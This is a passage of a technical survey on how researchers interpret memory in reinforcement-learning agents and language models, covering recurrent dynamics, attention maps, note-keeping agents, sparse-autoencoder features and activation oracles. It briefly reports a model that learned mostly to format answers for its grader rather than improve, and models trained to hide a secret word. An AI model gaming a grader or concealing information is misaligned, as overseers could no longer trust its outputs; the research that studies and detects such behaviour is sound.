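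Singh and colleagues instead describe the shapes the hidden state traces. In four of the five agents, the hidden state moved in approximate loops while the agent was lost and along funnel-like paths while the agent was tracking. The large movements in between had no clear structure.

They also calculated time constants from the matrix $J$ at the states the agents actually passed through. Each agent's longest time constant was between 57 and 117 steps (2.3 to 4.7 seconds), but most time constants were under about 12 steps. The calculation set all inputs to zero, although the simulated wind never stops, so these figures may not describe the agents' memory in normal flight. More direct evidence about memory comes from a comparison with networks that had no recurrent memory and received between 2 and 12 steps of past observations. The recurrent agents beat these networks on every type of plume,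 and by the most on the hardest ones.

After training, several eigenvalues of the recurrent weight matrix had magnitudes greater than 1. Eigenvalues this large don't necessarily make the hidden state grow without limit. In the one-entry memory above, the weight is 2, but the state settles at 0.958 because tanh flattens out. The recurrent weights alone describe the dynamics only near a hidden state of zero.

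### Tiny networks fitted to behaviour

One can fit a very small network to the choices that an animal or agent makes, instead of analysing a large one. *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* (Ji-An, Benna and Mattar, 2025) does this for monkeys, rats, mice and people in six tasks where rewards change over time. The network receives the previous choice and its outcome and learns to predict the next choice. For the animals, networks with one to four units predicted choices as well as larger ones. The tiny networks also predicted choices better than standard psychological models with the same number of changing variables.

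With one unit and two actions, a single plot can show the whole strategy. The horizontal axis is the current preference, $L = \ln(p_1/p_2)$, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities of the two actions. The vertical axis is the change in $L$ after a trial, with a separate curve for each combination of action and reward. A point where a curve crosses zero is a fixed point, because that combination leaves the preference unchanged there.

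After repeated failures, one monkey's preference moved towards indifference. A Bayesian learner that knows one action is always better would treat a failure as evidence for the other action, so the monkey's behaviour was closer to simple learning from reward. In a network with two units, the value of the chosen action drifted after a failure towards that of the other action instead of towards zero, a rule the standard models lacked. When Ji-An and colleagues added this rule to a standard model, the model predicted the monkey's choices almost as well as the network did.

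They used the same kind of plot on an artificial agent trained by meta-reinforcement learning, whose weights were fixed so that it could adapt only through its memory. In its task, each of two actions usually leads to its own second state but sometimes to the other. One of these states pays out more often, and the payout rates swap without warning. Earlier researchers had concluded that such agents use model-based learning, which estimates how good each state is and works out which action is likely to lead there. Ji-An and colleagues compared the agent's plot with those of several models fitted to its choices. It resembled the plot of a Bayesian learner that tracks only the probability that a given state is currently the better one.

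The match was not exact. In the Bayesian model, the current preference and the latest outcome determine the next preference, but in the agent the same preference and outcome could lead to different changes in preference, which appeared in the plot as several parallel lines. The agent's memory must therefore have kept other information about earlier trials. Mikulik and colleagues had similarly found that their networks distinguished histories that an optimal agent would treat as the same.

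### The loop through the environment

Fixed-point analysis holds the observation constant, but an agent's actions change what it observes next. When a lost plume-tracking agent spirals, for example, its wind readings rise and fall with every turn. The loop in its hidden state could come from the recurrent weights, from these changing inputs or from both.

Ger and Barak (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of RNNs in Closed-Loop Environments*, studied a case simple enough to calculate. A recurrent network has to bring a moving mass to rest at position 0 but observes only its position $x$, not its velocity $v$. Early in training, the recurrent weights have almost no effect and the network just pushes against the current position. With a force of $-0.04x$, the motion is

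$$\begin{pmatrix} x \\ v \end{pmatrix}_{t+1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ -0.04 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} x \\ v \end{pmatrix}_t$$

Analysing only the network would miss the instability here. The network's own eigenvalues are close to zero, so by itself it looks stable and retains almost nothing from one step to the next. But the matrix above has eigenvalues $1 \pm 0.2i$, with magnitude 1.02, so the mass swings back and forth about once every 32 steps, and each swing is larger than the last.

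Later in training, the recurrent weights grow and the network begins to infer the velocity. The eigenvalues of the combined system then fall below 1 in magnitude, and the mass comes to rest. Ger and Barak found that they had to track these combined eigenvalues to explain the stages of learning. Their exact results are for linear networks. They also computed the training gradients directly, whereas most agents have to estimate gradients from rewards.

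For policies without memory, *A Dynamical Systems Framework for Reinforcement Learning Safety and Robustness Verification* (2025) similarly combines the policy and the environment into one update rule. This approach is less developed for recurrent policies, and *Investigating Action Encodings in Recurrent Neural Networks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still lists a coupled analysis of agent and environment as future work. Calculating the eigenvalues of the combined system requires derivatives of the environment, so researchers would need a learned simulator for most games, like the one for CoinRun.

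One can also study the combined system by running it. In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained agents on small mazes and on games including CoinRun. The agents played the same level repeatedly and kept their memory between attempts. Once an agent had settled on a route, its hidden state followed a closed loop from one attempt to the next. To test whether the loops were stable, they ran pairs of simulations that started with a tiny difference between them and averaged the logarithm of that difference's growth per step. The average was mostly negative for trained agents, meaning the difference usually shrank, and positive for networks with random weights.

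Some of this repetition comes from the task, because every attempt begins at the same place. Li and colleagues reply that the hidden state must also produce the actions that lead to the same observations again, and they found such loops only in trained networks. They have not tested tasks without repeated attempts, where the hidden state may behave differently.

### What a simplified picture can leave out

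Plots of hidden states usually show two or three principal components, the directions with the most variance, but these need not be the directions that control behaviour. Suppose one entry of a hidden state has a standard deviation of 1 and another, unrelated to it, has 0.1. The first accounts for 99% of the variance, but if the policy depends only on the second, a plot of the first reveals nothing about the agent's choices. Large output weights can let a low-variance direction control behaviour. *Aligned and oblique dynamics in recurrent neural networks* gives a simple model in which a network of $N$ units can produce an output of about 1 while each unit's activity is only around $1/\sqrt{N}$, or 0.1 for 100 units.

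This was already a problem in Sussillo and Barak's memory network, where the input pulses acted outside the first three components. A plot of those three would show the state moving from one memory to another, but not the input pulses that caused the move. In the plume-tracking agents, the 10% of variance outside the main components could likewise contain something important.

Li and colleagues chose the directions that correlated most strongly with the agent's route. To test them, they gave an agent in a maze the values that an agent already settled on a route would have along these directions, and randomised the rest of its hidden state. It typically settled on the best route after about 50 steps, compared with 250 for an agent that had to explore. Randomising only the chosen directions removed this advantage, so the agent depends on them.

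A different limitation of a tiny fitted network, shared with minimised finite-state machines, is that it only has to match the behaviour in its data. In the corridor, the one-entry memory makes the same choices as an agent that stores the first arrow and ignores the second. A third arrow directly after the second could distinguish them. "Left, right, right" would take the one-entry memory to −0.04, so it would turn right, while the other agent would still turn left.

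## Agents whose memory is an attention window or a text

A recurrent agent can use an earlier observation only if its hidden state still holds the relevant information. A transformer agent's memory is a window of the last $W$ steps. It keeps its activations from those steps and can use them while they remain in the window, even if it has not used them before.

At step $t$, an attention head retrieves

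$$m_t = \sum_{s=t-W+1}^{t} w_{t,s}\,v_s$$

The calculation is the same as in the Box-World agent, except that the content $v_s$ comes from time steps instead of objects. Researchers can plot the weights $w_{t,s}$ to see which time steps a head attends to at each step. An LSTM or GRU has no such weights for individual time steps, because its update mixes all earlier steps into one vector.

However, the map can mislead. Suppose a corridor has ten steps, the window covers all 13 observations, and $v_s$ is 5 for a left arrow, −5 for a right arrow, and 0 for the wall and the junction. At the junction, the head gives a weight of 0.06 to the first arrow, 0.04 to the second, and 0.9 to the blank wall. "Left, right" then gives 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, and "right, left" gives −0.1. An agent that turns left whenever this number is positive follows the first arrow, although 90% of its attention is on the wall.

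With two layers, even an attention weight of 1 can point to the wrong observation. The first layer could combine both arrows at step 2 and store the count there, and the second layer could then attend from the junction only to step 2. The attention map would suggest that the agent follows the second arrow, but the vector at that step contains information about both.

Researchers can test what the agent uses by replacing the stored activations of one step with those from an episode where the arrow pointed the other way, then checking whether the agent turns the other way.

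### A Minecraft agent with a six-second window

*Interpretability in Action* (Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues, 2024) studies VPT, an agent that plays Minecraft from images. Its developers first trained it on 70,000 hours of video of people playing, then used reinforcement learning to train it to make a diamond pickaxe. The agent succeeds in about 2% of episodes and takes 3 to 10 minutes when it does, but its attention window holds only 128 frames, or 6.4 seconds.

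The agent may partly use the screen as external memory, since the tools it has already made are often visible there. But it also copes when the tools are in unusual places or appear only in a menu, which Jucys and colleagues take as a sign that it uses past frames.

VPT has 64 attention heads. For each moment, Jucys and colleagues took the largest weight that any head gave to each frame in the window. The last three or four frames always received attention, and so did a few key frames from further back. One key frame showed a block of stone that the agent had just broken, and another showed a message that it had made a stone pickaxe. Such frames could help the agent keep track of its stage in the task, but the researchers call this interpretation speculative.

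One head mostly attended to every fourth frame. It still did so when the researchers showed the agent the same frame 1,000 times, so the pattern can't be entirely a response to what the frames contain.

With its memory reset before every step, the agent barely managed to chop a single log and never crafted anything. It clearly depends on its memory, but some of the drop in performance may come from putting the network in an unfamiliar state, as with the blind navigation agents. The test also doesn't show whether the key frames matter.

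A more detailed experiment used a recorded episode of 300 frames, in which the agent attacked a villager standing under leaves, apparently mistaking him for a tree. The researchers set each of the 8,192 outputs of the attention heads to zero, one at a time, and recalculated the action probabilities for every frame. Zeroing an output made a noticeable difference only when the agent was uncertain, and not when the probability of attacking was close to 0% or 100%. Earlier researchers had removed a whole head that strongly affected the preference for attacking, and the agent still completed its tasks equally well.

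These results show that a prominent pattern on the attention map need not have much influence on the next action. The agent may still use what it attends to, because several outputs may carry the same information. Setting the attention to a key frame to zero would have tested the proposed explanation more directly, but the study didn't include this test.

The agent can also retain information from frames that have left the attention window. When Jucys and colleagues inserted a single image of the inventory menu, one head attended mainly to that frame for as long as it remained in the window. The action probabilities stayed slightly altered, by around 0.1%, even after the frame had left, because activations stored for later frames had been computed partly from it. With four layers, the agent could in principle receive information this way from about 500 frames back.

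### Decision transformers in grid worlds

A decision transformer learns from recorded episodes to predict the next action. Its input includes earlier observations and actions, along with the total reward still to come in the episode. After training, a user sets this total, and the network imitates successful episodes if it is high or failed ones if it is low.

Early analyses used networks small enough to examine component by component. One network had a single layer with two attention heads and had to reach a goal while avoiding moving obstacles. Removing one head could make it enter the goal even when the requested reward was −1, a setting in which it would normally avoid the goal. Removing the other head made it hit obstacles when the requested reward was 0.9. The network's only inputs were the current observation and the requested reward, so it had no memory of earlier steps.

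A larger model, with three layers and a window of nine steps, learned a task much like the corridor task. The agent sees a key or a ball at the start, walks down a corridor, and has to go to the matching object at the end. Unlike the arrows, this cue is always right. Swapping the key for a ball in the first observation strongly changed which turn the network favored. Copying activations between the two versions, one position at a time, indicated that the information passed directly from the early observation to the current one.

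In one arrangement of the objects, the network's action probabilities did not clearly favour either direction when the requested reward was high. If it always took its most probable action, it turned round, looked at the first object again and then went to the right place. Information about the cue must still have been available, because with a requested reward of zero the network turned towards the wrong object with a probability of 88%. This work was informal and covered only a few networks, but it shows why a change in behaviour that looks like forgetting, such as turning back to the first object, needs a second test.

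### Memories written in words

Language-model agents can also keep notes. In *MemHarness*, Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. The model's input covers only the last three steps, but it can search notes from earlier episodes. Each note contains a piece of advice and the observation that the advice came from.

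Before acting, the model compares the notes with its current situation and either writes new guidance or rejects all the notes. The reward depends almost entirely on completing the task, so nobody labels which notes the model should accept. The model completed 85.2% of ALFWorld tasks and 75.6% of WebShop tasks, compared with 76.4% and 66.1% for a model trained by reinforcement learning without notes. Removing the notes after training lowered these rates only to 83.0% and 73.6%, so most of the improvement came from training with notes rather than from reading them during the test.

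A written memory is easy to edit. To see whether the agent compares a note's source with the current situation, Wu and colleagues removed the source or replaced it with one from a random note:

| Source shown with the note | ALFWorld notes rejected | ALFWorld tasks completed | WebShop notes rejected | WebShop tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8.7% | 85.2% | 56.0% | 75.6% |
| None | 7.8% | 80.0% | 55.9% | 73.0% |
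| Random | 13.3% | 84.3% | 63.3% | 73.6% |

The wrong source increased rejections in both environments, while a missing source did not, so the content of the source affects the decision. The effect is modest, since the agent in ALFWorld still accepted almost 87% of notes with a random source, perhaps because many contain general advice that is useful in any situation. If the source mainly serves to filter out unsuitable notes, it is harder to explain why a missing source did more damage in ALFWorld than a wrong one.

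In another test, a language model made 1,000 small edits to the current situation, each intended to make a note inapplicable. The rate at which notes were rejected rose from 0.6% to 6.4% in ALFWorld and from 72.1% to 78.8% in WebShop. In 37.3% of the edited ALFWorld cases, the tested model relayed the advice unchanged, either because it missed the edit or because the advice still applied. The test measured only what the model wrote, not what it did next.

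A model's written reasoning also serves as memory, because each word becomes part of the input for the words that follow. But developers report that the reasoning is an incomplete record of what the model computes.

### Following features through reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can change how a model produces this text. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, tracked such changes in a model with 1.5 billion parameters as it trained on mathematical problems. Because separately trained sparse autoencoders often find different features, they trained a single one on activations from all checkpoints, including the original model (13 in the main training run), then kept its directions fixed. They measured the change in a feature as its average activation at the end of the problem text in the fully trained model minus the same average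 in the original model.

Most of the change was in about ten features, and the largest change in layer 27 of 28 was almost five times the largest in layer 6. The researchers labeled each feature by looking at the text on which it was most active. The features that became stronger responded to arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks and the beginnings of steps. Some of those that became weaker responded to the objects and units in a problem.

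The training reward required the correct answer inside particular tags. To test whether the strengthened features were responsible for the improvement, Du and colleagues added their directions to the original model's activations:

| Model | Correct answer in any format | Required tags present | Correct answer in the required tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 27.5% | 9.2% | 5.0% |
| Original with the features added | 33.3% | 60.0% | 19.2% |
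| After reinforcement learning | 30.8% | 53.3% | 17.5% |

The number of rewarded answers more than tripled during training, but the model barely improved at mathematics. It mainly learned to put its answers where the grading program could find them. Adding the features had much the same effect, while adding random directions did not.

Another 2,000 training steps raised the share of correct math answers, in any format, from 30.0% to 40.8%. Removing a group of features involved in arithmetic from a trained model reduced its accuracy on one set of problems from 35.8% to 24.2%. Setting the same features to a fixed level in the original model gave only about 6 of the 34 percentage points that training had added. The features stayed active while the trained model wrote its solution but faded in the original. Holding them at a fixed level evidently can't reproduce a process that has to develop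 over many words.

The autoencoder failed to capture about half the variance in the activations, so the analysis may have missed important changes outside its features. The removal experiments gave clear results only for the smallest of the three model sizes tested.

### Asking another model what an activation means

All these methods leave a person to interpret a direction, an attention map or a set of examples. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained a language model to answer questions about activations in ordinary sentences. The oracle is a copy of the model under study with some additional training. Its input contains a question and several placeholder symbols. At each placeholder, the researchers add an activation vector $v$ from the original model to the oracle's own activation $h$:

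$$h' = h + \lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

The scaling gives the added vector the same length as $h$, whichever layer it came from.

The oracle trained on about a million examples of three kinds. It answered questions about the instructions the original model had received, answered yes-or-no questions such as whether a text was positive, and predicted up to 20 words or word fragments before or after the place the activations came from. The prediction examples need no human labels, because the text itself contains the correct answer.

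The oracle's answer may be fluent but invented. The oracle may also answer correctly by reconstructing the original text from the activations and answering from that, which would reveal nothing about what the model had computed. Karvonen and colleagues therefore tested the oracle on information that was absent from the text.

One test used models trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that read the model's internals. In another test, models had learned facts about 100 invented people, and the prompt contained only a person's name. Oracles for three openly available models answered questions about these people correctly about 14% of the time, compared with 5% without oracle training. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 answered correctly 35% of the time. The oracles can recover some information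 that isn't in the text, but most of their answers in these tests were wrong. They also weren't trained to express uncertainty, so a wrong answer can sound as confident as a correct one.

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce these problems in *Building Better Activation Oracles*. They split a model's written reasoning in two and trained the oracle to answer questions about the second part from activations in the first. They chose questions that were hard to answer from the text of the first part alone. The oracle's answers became more specific, but at first they also contained more invented details. Further changes raised its score for avoiding such details from 68.8% to 84.6%, though Bauer and colleagues say their oracles "still hallucinate frequently".

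Repeating the question can help. On a secret-word task, single answers were correct 46.6% of the time. Accepting a word only when at least eight of ten answers agreed kept 19.4% of the cases, and 94.3% of those were correct. Per 1,000 cases, that leaves 183 correct answers and 11 wrong ones, instead of 466 correct and 534 wrong. The researchers could measure this because they knew the secret words, but when the answer is unknown, ten matching replies might all reflect the same bias in the oracle.

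How a question is asked also matters. Some oracles tend to answer "no" to everything. On one yes-or-no task, an oracle was right only half the time, no better than guessing, but the relative probabilities of "yes" and "no" separated the two kinds of case quite well (AUROC 0.83). *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a similar precaution, which is to ask a two-answer question with the answers in both orders and average the results.

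An oracle may also fail to mention information that an activation contains. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what an activation contains from what the oracle can put into words, and reports that additional training can leave an oracle with blind spots for particular concepts. An oracle's failure to mention a concept is therefore as ambiguous as a linear probe's failure to detect one.

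### Words that the model is ready to say

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, obtain words from an activation without training a second model to describe it. They calculate how a small change in the activation $h_{\ell,t}$, at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, would change the final layer's activations there and at later positions, and average this over 1,000 texts:

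$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

Gurnee and colleagues' Jacobian lens applies $J_\ell$ to an activation, then uses the model's normal output stage to score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary. The highest-scoring ones are those that the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to output now or later.

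In one example, the model had to compute 3² − 2 without writing it out while copying an unrelated sentence. The lens showed "nine" in some layers and "seven" in later ones, although neither word appeared in the output.

To test whether the model uses what such words represent, the researchers told it to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Before it answered, they swapped the lens direction for its choice with the direction for another item. The new item was then among the five most probable answers in 88% of trials. For example, when the model was about to say "soccer", it said "rugby" instead.

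They also derived a direction for each concept without the lens. They took the model's activation just before it answered a request to talk about the concept and subtracted the average activation for other concepts. They then split this direction into a part that a few lens directions could reproduce and a remainder. The first part accounted for only 6–7% of the direction's variance, but swapping it moved the new item into the top five in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder, scaled to the same size, did so in 5%.

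These interventions make the lens more trustworthy than a description that merely sounds right, but the lens misses some things that the model uses. When the model continued a story set in the past, it used the correct tense, yet "past" did not appear in the lens. When the model was instead asked when the events took place, the word did appear as it read the same story.

In its basic form, the lens gives only single words or word fragments, so a relation such as "the key is nearer than the enemy" would at best appear as a few separate words. The lens also requires a network with a vocabulary. For the Sokoban agent, which has no vocabulary, the same calculation could only rank the four moves.
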